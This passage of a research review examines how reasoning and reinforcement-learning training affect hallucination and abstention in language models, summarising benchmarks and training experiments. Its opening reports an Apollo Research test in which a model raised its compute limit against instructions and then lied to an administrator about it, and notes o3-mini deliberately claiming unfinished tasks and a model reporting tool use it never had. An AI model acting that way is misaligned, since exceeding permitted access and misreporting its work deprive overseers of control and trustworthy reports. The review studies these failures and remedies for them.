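Halstead and Westover argue that deception by o3-mini could result from a different part of its training, deliberative alignment, in which OpenAI teaches a model to reason through written safety rules before it answers. They asked o3-mini to work through a piece of code exactly as written, and to be careful because the correctness of the answer mattered. Models sometimes claim to have finished such tasks when they can't do them, and o3-mini's chain of thought showed that its deception was often intentional. Halstead and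 Westover also suggest other explanations and experiments to distinguish between them. OpenAI's reasoning models learned from both safety rules and rewards for correct answers, so finding the same habit across these models doesn't show which of the two caused it.

A model can give a false report even when it has the correct information. The system card includes a test by Apollo Research, an organization that studies deception by AI models, in which a model had 100 computing credits, too few for its task, and instructions not to change the limit. It raised the limit to 500. When an administrator later asked about the unusual usage, the model replied that it had stayed within the original limit and invented another reason for the success of its experiment. Teaching a model to recognize what it doesn't know wouldn't prevent this kind of false report.

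### GPT-5 and rewards for admitting failure

OpenAI reported large improvements in both kinds of falsehood in its *GPT-5 System Card*, published in August 2025. To measure factual errors, it gave the models web access and prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations. Another model, also with web access, checked the claims in each response. Compared with o3, the reasoning version of GPT-5 had a 65% lower share of claims containing an error and a 78% lower share of responses containing a major error. These are relative reductions on a different test, so they can't be added to the PersonQA series.

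To make GPT-5 less likely to claim actions it hadn't taken, OpenAI trained it on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. When asked about images that OpenAI had removed, o3 answered confidently 86.7% of the time and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. In a sample of conversations like those of real users, the share of reasoning responses that OpenAI classed as deceptive fell from 4.8% for o3 to 2.1% for GPT-5.

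The drop on missing images suggests that developers can train this habit away with a suitable reward while still using reinforcement learning for reasoning. It is less clear how much the new reward contributed, because GPT-5 differed from o3 in other ways and OpenAI didn't publish results for a version trained without the impossible tasks. The test also closely resembled the situations OpenAI had trained the model to handle, so the smaller improvement in ordinary conversations may better reflect what users noticed.

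### How AA-Omniscience counts hallucinations

Companies choose which tests to include in their system cards, and change the selection from one release to the next. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, puts the same questions to models from many developers. Its original 6,000 questions, drawn from academic and industry sources, cover 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). A model can decline to answer.

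The benchmark's hallucination rate is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

This hallucination rate divides a model's wrong answers by the number of questions it didn't answer correctly, whereas an ordinary error rate divides them by the total number of questions.

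On PersonQA, o3 failed to give a correct answer to 41 of every 100 questions, getting 33 wrong and declining 8. By this formula, its hallucination rate would be 33/41, or 80%, compared with 48/64 (75%) for o4-mini and 16/53 (30%) for o1. So o4-mini would have a lower hallucination rate than o3 even though it gave false answers to many more questions (48% against 33%), because it also declined more.

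A model can therefore have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate on the benchmark, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Any model could reach 0% by declining every question.

To account for this, the benchmark also has a net score, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. Wrong answers lower this score and declining to answer doesn't, whereas a wrong guess carries no penalty on tests that score only accuracy. By this measure, o1 would rank first on PersonQA with 31, ahead of o3 with 26 and o4-mini with −12, even though o3 had the most correct answers.

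### The models of 2026

When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus came first because it hallucinated relatively little. OpenAI's and xAI's best models ranked just behind it and owed their high rank mainly to answering more questions correctly.

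Over the following year, hallucination rates moved in both directions. Three releases in the summer and early autumn of 2026 changed as follows:

| New model and its predecessor | Earlier hallucination rate | New hallucination rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, after Opus 4.8 (July) | 36% | 50% | +7 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1, after Fable 5 (September) | 63.6% | 72.6% | +1.8 points |
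| GPT-6 Astra, after GPT-5.6 Sol (September) | 92% | 51% | +4 points |

Claude Opus 5 resembles o3 in that it knew more than its predecessor but, as Artificial Analysis (2026) notes, also answered more often when it was uncertain. Claude Fable 5.1's hallucination rate was nine points higher than Fable 5's, but its share of wrong answers across all questions rose by only about two points. By the figures in Artificial Analysis (2026), Fable 5 answered 65.4% of all questions correctly and about 22.0% wrongly, and Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% correctly and about 23.8% wrongly. The hallucination rate rose more because it counts wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly, and that group also shrank.

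The results for GPT-6 Astra are more encouraging. When its predecessor didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer 92% of the time and rarely declined to answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this rate fell to 51% with Astra, which was also more accurate, so the improvement didn't come from declining questions that its predecessor could answer. Longer reasoning didn't help further, since Astra's net score was 44 at high effort and 43 at the next setting up.

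Google's models changed most. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a hallucination rate 38 points lower than that of Gemini 3 Pro, which had done badly on this measure, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Gemini 4 Argon, the successor to 3.1 Pro Preview, came out in September 2026 and scored 23 points higher on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which measures overall model ability. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the gain partly to fewer hallucinations.

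In late October Artificial Analysis revised the benchmark, removing questions that had become too easy or were already public, correcting ambiguous ones and adding new ones. The revised set has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that models scored two points lower on it on average, so the year's gains don't come from an easier test. Memorization is also unlikely to explain the gains, because net scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

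On the revised test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4%, the lowest of any model listed at the start of November. Google's next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had the second lowest, at 11%, followed by Command A+, from the Canadian company Cohere, at 14%. Carbon also had the highest net score, 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 still had the highest accuracy, at 68%. A year earlier, Anthropic had led because its model made few false claims, and Google had one of the worst hallucination rates.

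Rankings on Artificial Analysis' overall index indicate little about hallucination rates, because hallucination makes up only 5% of the index. If a model cut its hallucination rate from 70% to 20% and nothing else changed, its overall score would rise by just 2.5 points. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first in November with 65 points (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*), with GPT-6.2 Astra second and Gemini 4 Neon third (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any open model in late October, with 46 points, but that score also indicates little about its hallucination rate. Its developer had not yet released its weights at the time.

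Google says Gemini 4 Neon has the lowest hallucination rate of any of its models so far, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The result comes from Google's internal tests in Antigravity, its software for coding agents, so it concerns a different kind of work from recalling facts.

The gap between Carbon and Fable 5.1 is easier to judge as a count of answers. Their published scores imply roughly the following results for every 100 questions:

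| | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 |

Both are among the strongest reasoning models of 2026, and both come from companies that rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Yet one gives more than four times as many false answers as the other. This gap would be surprising if training against a verifier determined how often a model guesses instead of abstaining. The companies haven't published enough about their methods to explain the gap. Google may have rewarded abstention, used different example responses or made its model more reluctant to answer.

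Because of that reluctance, Carbon gives about nine fewer correct answers per 100 questions than Fable 5.1. By these figures, Carbon is more useful if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. That is almost certainly true for a lawyer looking up a precedent, but someone collecting ideas to check later might reasonably prefer Fable.

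## Experiments on whether reasoning training causes false answers (from May 2025)

From May 2025, researchers studied how reasoning training affects false answers by training models themselves or by testing models saved at successive stages of training. These methods are more direct than comparing releases, which can't isolate the effect of the training. The researchers had reason to expect more false answers, because a verifier may reward a guess but never rewards an admission of ignorance.

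### When a guess pays

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing an answer correctly. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the guess scores 0.1 on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing has the higher average score whenever there is any chance of being right.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs c points and the chance of being right is p, a guess is worth p − c(1 − p) on average. That is more than zero only when

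p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 1, the threshold is 1/2, and the 10% guess is worth 0.1 − 0.9, or −0.8. With c = 3, the threshold is 3/4. A model that is 60% sure should therefore answer when c = 1, where answering is worth 0.2, and abstain when c = 3, where answering is worth −0.6.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this arithmetic in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to explain why false answers persist. They mainly criticize the benchmarks developers use to compare models. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit but may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains false statements. Developers who want a high ranking therefore have a reason to produce models that guess.

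"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for 75%, which doesn't match its own formula.) When the threshold is stated, a single model can be the best at every setting, because it can adjust how readily it answers. Otherwise, the ranking of models depends on a penalty that isn't in their instructions.

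To illustrate the problem, OpenAI's blog post about the paper compares two of the company's small reasoning models on SimpleQA, the test of obscure facts. The last three rows below apply the penalties above to the published percentages.

| SimpleQA | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined | 1% | 52% |
| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
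| Score with c = 1 | −51 | −4 |
| Score with c = 3 | −201 | −56 |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini. But it answered 51 more questions in every hundred, giving two more right answers and 49 more wrong ones. At c = 3, a model that declined every question would score higher than both.

These errors start before reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a base model will make some even if its training text contained no false statements. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't memorized. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach the model either to abstain or to guess in these cases.

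The arithmetic shows which behavior earns the most reward, but not what a model learns in a real training run. Ordinary math training consists of problems that have answers, so declining to answer is never right. The model might learn to attempt every math problem and still admit that it doesn't know someone's birthday. Experiments are needed to find out whether the habit of always answering spreads beyond math.

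### Refusals before and after math training

In the most direct test, *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (May 2025), Shi, Zhao and Song trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition math problems, with a verifier that rewarded correct answers. Every prompt ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They then asked the models questions that have no answer.

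Some of these came from an existing set of unanswerable word problems. Another set had factual questions, such as where all the aliens are. The researchers made a third set by having OpenAI's o3-mini damage ordinary competition problems, for example by deleting a condition. One of these problems was about a number erased from a list of consecutive integers. After ordinary math training, a model assumed the list originally had 18 numbers and confidently answered 37.

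All four models refused less often after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. The drop occurred within a single training run, and math problems with a verifier were enough to cause it. Even before training, the models answered most of the questions they should have declined. The scoring somewhat exaggerates how often the models failed to decline, because it counted only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the designated answer box and gave no credit to a model that explained in its own words what was missing.

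Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with damaged ones and rewarded the model for declining to answer them. The table compares this mix with ordinary math training for the three larger models.

| | Refusals, unanswerable word problems | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, MATH-500 | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
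| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |

Refusals rose far above their level before any math training. Accuracy fell slightly on one math test and more on the other, though the AMC test has only 40 problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly responded to the 10% mix and needed 30%. When unanswerable problems replaced half the training set, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

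The results on factual questions are surprising because the models had learned to decline only math problems. Shi and colleagues infer that the models had learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, but their data can't rule out that the models simply refused factual questions. All the factual questions in the test were unanswerable and all the answerable questions were math, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 99%. The training data may also have encouraged some unjustified refusals. In a manual check of 300 samples, about 13% of o3-mini's changes had failed to make the problem properly unanswerable.

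### Abstention after each stage of training

The open recipe Tülu 3 offers another way to isolate the verifier's effect, because its developers released the model after each training stage. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, June 2025) tested these versions on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model shouldn't answer outright. Some rest on a false premise or have no known answer. Others leave out essential information. For example, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Any response that expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem counted as abstaining, which is a more generous standard than requiring an exact phrase.

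SFT and the next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), each made Tülu 3 better at abstaining on most kinds of question. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Abstention then got worse in the last stage, RLVR on math and checkable instructions. The results were consistent at 8 and 70 billion parameters. On questions with missing details, however, abstention had already dropped sharply during SFT, before the verifier was used, perhaps because the training examples included few such questions.

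Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama 3.3 70B and s1.1, with the chat models they came from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. Both had learned to reason by imitating examples, not by reinforcement learning, although the figure is often quoted as evidence about reinforcement learning. Imitation evidently passes on the habit of abstaining less. The reasoning models abstained less even on math and science questions, where their performance had improved.

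The models expressed more doubt in their chains of thought than in their answers. They often wrote that information was missing, then supplied their own and gave a definite result. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), a later study of unsolvable problems, also found that reasoning models internally represent that a problem can't be solved but fail to state it. If so, the training has damaged the models' ability to recognize when to abstain less than their tendency to do it, which should make the damage easier to repair. A system prompt describing when to abstain improved results for both chat and reasoning models, although Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it solves the underlying problem.

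### Tools that don't exist

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models admit when they can't do what the user asks, as o3 failed to do when it claimed to have run code. Each request required one of 296 software tools, and the model didn't have that tool. In half of the tests it had no tools at all, and in the other half it had one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In one test without tools, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was told to look up the Blue Elephant Restaurant with an address tool, and it reported using the tool and finding the restaurant at "123 Delicious St, Foodville".

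The researchers then trained this model with GRPO on the school math problems in GSM8K. As its math improved, it invented or misused tools more often in both tests. They published the result as curves without exact figures, and trained only one model of modest size. Still, the math problems didn't involve tools, so the model can't have learned this behavior by practicing with tools.

Training on tasks that did require tools had a much larger effect. The researchers ran this training twice, once with a reasoning step before each tool call and once without:

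| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hallucinations with no tool | Hallucinations with an irrelevant tool | Reward on the tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

They conclude that reasoning, more than reinforcement learning in general, drives the increase. The two runs used the same data, reward and settings, which makes this a better comparison than most. But the model that reasoned also learned much more, since its reward rose by 0.23, compared with 0.06 for the other. Every training task came with the tools it needed, so a model that learned the tasks better would also have learned more firmly that a suitable tool is always available. Comparing the two runs at the same reward would help separate these explanations.

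General damage to the model doesn't explain why it got worse at detecting that it had no tools. Its score for following format instructions fell only from 62.4 to 59.8, and its score on a separate test of multi-step tool use rose from 13.6 to 23.5.

*The Reasoning Trap* also looks for a cause inside the network. After math training, the model's internal activity was almost unchanged on math problems (a similarity above 0.9, where 1 means identical) but had changed more on tool requests, with similarity below 0.75 in some layers. The researchers suggest that math training disturbs the parts of the network that handle tools. However, training on tool tasks changed the activity by about the same amount for tool requests as for math problems. It also produced by far the most invented tools, so the amount of change is a poor guide to the amount of hallucination.

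### The same models, better and worse

Another study from May 2025 seemed to find the opposite. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested released models on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and found that the effect depended on how developers had trained the model. Four models trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning did better than their counterparts without reasoning. Models with only one of the two stages mostly did worse. For example, MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, which had reinforcement learning but no SFT, answered 15.5% of the trivia questions correctly, compared with 45.4% for its base model.

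Two of the models that improved also appear in *The Reasoning Trap*, where they did worse:

| | SimpleQA, right | TriviaQA, right | Hallucinations with no tool | Hallucinations with an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.8% | 76.8% | 10.8% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.5% | 79.0% | 17.6% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 5.8% | 61.1% | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 6.7% | 65.1% | 8.8% | 50.7% |

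These results are compatible because the tests reward opposite behavior. Yao and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean low accuracy on questions that all have answers. A model can raise its accuracy by recalling more or by guessing more often, and declining a question scores the same as answering it falsely. The tool requests can't be fulfilled, so the only good response is to decline. A model that attempts an answer more often will do better on the trivia and worse on the requests for missing tools. Similarly, o3 gave both more right answers and more false ones than o1 on PersonQA.

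A third measure is the share of false statements in a model's long answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) found that, on six benchmarks of this kind, R1's hallucination rate was 10 percentage points higher than V3's, and the rate of Alibaba's QwQ-32B was 13 points higher than Qwen2.5-32B's. So R1 recalls obscure facts slightly more often than V3, but a larger share of the statements in its long answers is false.

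The claim that SFT followed by reinforcement learning protects a model from giving false answers is weaker than it looks. Yao and colleagues trained no models themselves, and they acknowledge that a stricter comparison would have to control the data and settings. For Qwen3-32B, they compared the same weights with reasoning mode on and off, which shows the benefit of thinking before answering but doesn't isolate the effect of any training stage. DeepSeek's results include a counterexample, since R1-Zero had no SFT and still did better than V3 on SimpleQA.

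Some of the reported losses are failures to answer rather than false statements. In one example, DeepMath-Zero, another model trained without SFT, repeated the same invented line of television dialogue until it ran out of space and never gave an answer. Such looping appeared in 17.8% of its wrong answers on SimpleQA, compared with 5.6% for GLM-4-Z1-32B, which was trained with both stages. A user would notice the looping at once but could mistake a confident false answer for a true one. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey from January 2026, still describes it as debated whether models with both stages hallucinate more.

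### Does longer thinking make it worse?

If reasoning itself caused false answers, models should give more of them when they reason for longer. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by cutting off s1.1's chain of thought at limits ranging from 512 to 4,096 tokens. At higher limits, the model solved more problems, but it got no better at abstaining on one set of unanswerable math problems and got worse on another. Results were mixed when they varied o1's reasoning effort setting.

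Two benchmarks found that having a model reason more had little effect on its overall hallucination rate. *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about things that don't exist, found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models than in chat models. But giving a model a larger reasoning budget didn't raise its rate, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B did better at medium effort than at low. *HalluWorld* (2026), which asks about a small simulated grid world, found that GPT-5.5 hallucinated in 4.8% of cases both with reasoning off and at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% with maximum reasoning. Almost all of that increase came from questions about cause and effect, where the rate rose from 19.7% to 27.1%.

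This makes it unlikely that false statements accumulate as reasoning gets longer. The difference between reasoning models and chat models on *PhantomBench* must then come largely from what the models learned in training, or from having a reasoning step at all, and less from the length of that step. This is better for developers, because they can change what a model learns without making it reason less.

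The pattern also appears in models that can read images. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) compared eight such reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. All eight hallucinated more than the original models on five tests of whether a model describes what is actually in a picture.

### What it costs to teach abstention

*The Reasoning Trap* first tested a prompt instruction forbidding the model to use tools it hadn't been given. On requests with no tool available, this reduced the hallucination rate of the model trained with reasoning only from 90.2% to 87.5%. The researchers then applied DPO, using pairs of responses in which the better one admitted that a tool was missing or, if the tool was there, used it correctly. The rate fell to 55.8%, but the reward on ordinary tool tasks also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34, undoing almost half of the model's gain from tool training.

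*The Reasoning Trap* calls this trade-off unavoidable, which is a stronger claim than its evidence supports. The researchers tried two remedies on one model, and applied both after the model had learned the habit through reinforcement learning. They didn't try changing the reward during that training.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did so for factual questions. It compared two rewards under GRPO. The ordinary reward gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The other gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a false answer, which corresponds to c = 1 in the formula above.

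Suppose a model answers a question eight times, with one right answer, six false ones and one "I don't know". Under the ordinary reward, the right answer has an advantage of about +2.65 and the other seven all have −0.38, so the update discourages "I don't know" as much as a false answer. Under the three-way reward, the mean is −0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.70, which gives the right answer an advantage of +2.33, the abstention +0.90 and each false answer −0.54. The abstention has a positive advantage because false answers outnumber right ones in this group. If five answers had been right and two false, the mean would have been positive and the update would have discouraged abstaining. The three-way reward therefore trains the model to answer when it is right more often than not, without anyone having to label the questions it can't answer.

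Wei and colleagues trained two models on one set of questions and tested them on four sets. The table shows the models' average results without search access, as percentages of all questions. The last column is the remainder.

| | Right | False | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| with the right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| with the three-way reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
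| Qwen2.5 7B before training | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| with the right-or-wrong reward | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| with the three-way reward | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

This is the cleanest evidence that the reward determines how often a model guesses. With the same algorithm, questions and starting models, one change to the reward moved Llama from always answering to declining almost half the time. As expected from the arithmetic, the ordinary reward raised accuracy by a few points and eliminated abstention.

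With the three-way reward, Llama gave 5.7 fewer right answers and 42.8 fewer false ones per hundred questions than with the ordinary reward. On balance, only about 12% of the answers it gave up would have been right, far below the 50% at which guessing becomes worthwhile. For Qwen the figure is about 15%. When the models could read search results, Llama trained with the three-way reward answered 44.4% of questions correctly and 18.8% falsely. Both figures were better than before training, though the ordinary reward reached 52.2% correct.

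Several checks suggest that the models declined selectively. On a subset of questions that almost no method answered correctly, Llama declined 84.5% of the time, whereas after ordinary training it gave false answers to nearly all of them. On school math, which wasn't part of its training, its accuracy rose slightly, from 83.0% to 84.6%, and it declined only 2.7% of the problems. A version that had learned by imitation to say "I don't know" declined 91.3% of the same problems and solved 2.4%. The experiment with damaged math problems couldn't rule out this kind of excessive refusal.

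The value of the reward for abstaining also matters. When Wei and colleagues set it to +0.5, Llama (with search results) declined 33.7% of the questions in the main test set and answered 15.8% falsely. At −0.5, it declined 15.4% and answered 26.9% falsely. At 0, it declined 24.0% and answered 19.4% falsely, which was the best balance if a false answer cancels out a right one, though a hospital and a quiz app would presumably weigh false and right answers differently.

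### Rewarding true statements in long answers

A three-way reward works for short questions with known answers. A biography or an explanation may contain fifty statements, some true and some false, so no verifier can check it against a single reference. Chen and colleagues therefore built a reward from VeriScore, which uses a language model to split a response into claims and check each one against web search results. The original program took about two minutes per response, which is too slow for reinforcement learning. They reduced this to under five seconds by running many steps at once.

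Rewarding the share of true claims alone didn't work. The model learned to write short answers with little detail, because one correct statement is much easier to produce than fifty. The next obvious step is to reward detail as well, but then a model can change the subject to something it knows. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version replied that he was an immigration attorney, offered more information on immigration law, and went on to list many correct facts about that. The final reward has a term for each problem:

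R = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · B

Here T is the number of claims in the response and F is the number that are true. B is 1 if a language model prefers the response to the untrained model's, and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ set how much detail and general quality count.

In an invented example, a cautious answer makes four claims, all true, and a longer one makes fifty, of which forty are true. The first term is higher for the cautious answer, at 0.80 against 0.78, but the logarithm is higher for the longer one, at 3.71 against 1.61. With λ at 0.1, the totals before the quality term are 0.96 for the cautious answer and 1.16 for the longer one, so the longer answer scores higher despite its ten false claims. The choice of λ therefore determines how many false claims a more detailed answer can contain and still score higher.

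Chen and colleagues report that training lowered their model's hallucination rate by 23.1 percentage points across the six benchmarks. Its answers also contained 23% more true facts, and a model acting as judge rated them at least as helpful as before. The training used GRPO, as R1's did, and taught the model to write a chain of thought before answering. Here the reward covered false statements, and they became less common, although they had increased elsewhere with the same method.

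This check covers only the final answer. Li and Ng, in *The Hallucination Dilemma* (2025), also check the reasoning. Their method compares each step in the chain of thought with supplied evidence and adjusts the credit for the words in that step. A false step, such as the false remark about a theorem that ordinary GRPO rewards along with the rest of a correct proof, can then lose credit even when the final answer is right. They found fewer hallucinations and better math scores in Qwen2.5 and Llama models, but the method needs evidence for each step, which many real questions don't come with.

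### Errors that people miss

Making fewer false statements may not be enough if the remaining ones are harder to spot. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, studied this in models that read images. They had five volunteers judge each statement about a picture, giving each person 20 seconds. Most people see at once that a cloudy sky isn't "clear and cloudless", but it is much harder to tell whether a boat is made of wood.

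They used the results to set the penalty for each question. If a share a of the volunteers judged it correctly, the penalty for a wrong response from the model is proportional to 1 − a. An error that only one person in five would catch therefore gets four times the penalty of one that four in five would catch. The training program also raises all the penalties when heavily penalized errors exceed a set limit, and lowers them when those errors fall below it.

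The table gives the accuracy of three models on the questions that people found hard to check:

| | Before training | Trained for accuracy only | Trained with the added penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 27.9% | 44.5% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.9% | 58.9% | 64.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 32.7% | 56.8% | 65.1% |

Training for accuracy alone already reduced these errors considerably, so an ordinary reward for correctness didn't make the models less truthful here. But it removed obvious errors more effectively than those people tend to miss. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-3B went from 50.5% to 76.6% on the questions that people found easy. A larger share of the remaining errors are therefore hard to notice, and readers who catch fewer mistakes may think the model makes fewer than it does.

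The added penalty further reduced hard-to-spot errors, and overall accuracy was slightly higher than with accuracy-only training for all three models. A simpler version with a fixed penalty did better overall on the two Qwen models. In a blind test, ten people looked at 100 false image descriptions from each version of the LLaVA model. They caught 70% of those from the untrained model, and they caught a larger share of those from the model trained with the penalty, in less time. Pang and colleagues trained on questions about pictures, not math, and the penalties require new human judgments for each new kind of question.

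## Whether math training erodes or improves other skills (from July 2025)

Math training might have side effects other than a readiness to guess. Huan, Li and colleagues looked for them in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) by comparing more than 20 open reasoning models with the models they came from. Most of those trained by reinforcement learning had kept or improved their other skills, while those trained to imitate example solutions had lost some. If that holds generally, the example solutions that developers use alongside a verifier cause more of the loss than the verifier does.

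### A measure of transfer

Huan and colleagues sorted twelve benchmarks into math, other reasoning (such as coding and graduate-level science) and tasks that need little reasoning. The last group has four tests: CoQA (questions about a passage), MC-TACO (common sense about time), IFEval (following format instructions) and HaluEval (telling facts from hallucinations). For each group they averaged the model's relative gains over its starting model, and then compared the result with the gain in math:

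transferability index = 100 × (average relative gain on the other tasks) / (average relative gain on math)

An index of 50 means the model's relative gain on the other tasks was half its relative gain on math. If a model got better at math, a negative index means it got worse at the other tasks.

On the tasks that need little reasoning, all nine SFT models in the published results have a negative index, from −3 to −166. Five of the six models trained by reinforcement learning have a positive index, from 11 to 105. The sixth, DAPO-Qwen-32B, scored −6.8, about the same as the SFT model LIMO-32B at −6.7.

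However, the two groups started from different types of model. All six reinforcement learning models began as base models, which follow instructions badly and can improve with almost any further training. Seven of the nine SFT models began as chat models, which already followed instructions better and so could lose more of that ability.

### The same problems, learned two ways

For a fairer comparison, Huan and colleagues trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same 47,000 math problems. They trained one copy with SFT on correct solutions, including chains of thought, written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. They trained another with GRPO, using a verifier and no KL penalty.

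| | Before training | SFT | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, average of four tests | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for the RLVR model's average on other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0.)

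The RLVR model did not get worse on any of these tests, which is good evidence that math training with a verifier needn't damage such skills. The evidence that it improves them is weaker. The model's index for tasks that need little reasoning is 29, but it would be about 5 without CoQA, where the base model scored so low that a rise of 18 points counts as a gain of 182%.

The SFT model's losses may also be partly an artifact of the scoring. Random guessing between "true" and "false" would score about 50% on a test like HaluEval, so a score of 2.3% suggests that the scoring program often failed to find an answer in the model's output. Users would still notice if a model buried a simple answer in pages of reasoning, but that is probably easier to fix than a model no longer knowing the answer.

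The two runs differed in learning rate as well as method. SFT used a rate fifty times as high as the reinforcement learning run did, and a higher rate changes a model more at each step.

### How far each model moved

Huan and colleagues tried to explain the difference by measuring how far each model had drifted from the base model. For one measure, they recorded each model's internal activity on a set of questions, reduced each record to the two directions in which the activity varied most, and calculated how far the average position had moved. On math questions it moved 8.5 units in the RLVR model and 19.2 in the SFT model. But on the tasks with little reasoning, where the SFT model did much worse, the distances were almost equal, at 36.9 and 38.2. A third copy of the base model, trained by SFT on solutions without long reasoning, moved 113.7 units and yet did better on these tasks than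 the other SFT model. This kind of internal movement is a poor guide to lost skills, as it was to invented tool calls in *The Reasoning Trap*.

The other measures, which concern word choice, separate the models more clearly. On IFEval prompts, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.019 for the RLVR model and 0.283 for the third copy. Huan and colleagues also checked how the base model would have ranked each token that a trained model wrote. A token's shift is the number of tokens the base model ranked above it. The average shift was about 1 for the RLVR model and 10.6 for the third copy.

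One prompt asked for a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets. Only 14 of the RLVR model's tokens differed from the base model's first choices, including the brackets and the word "formally". The main SFT model had 158 such tokens, many of them "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", because it had learned to deliberate at length even when writing an email.

### Why a model's own samples keep it close

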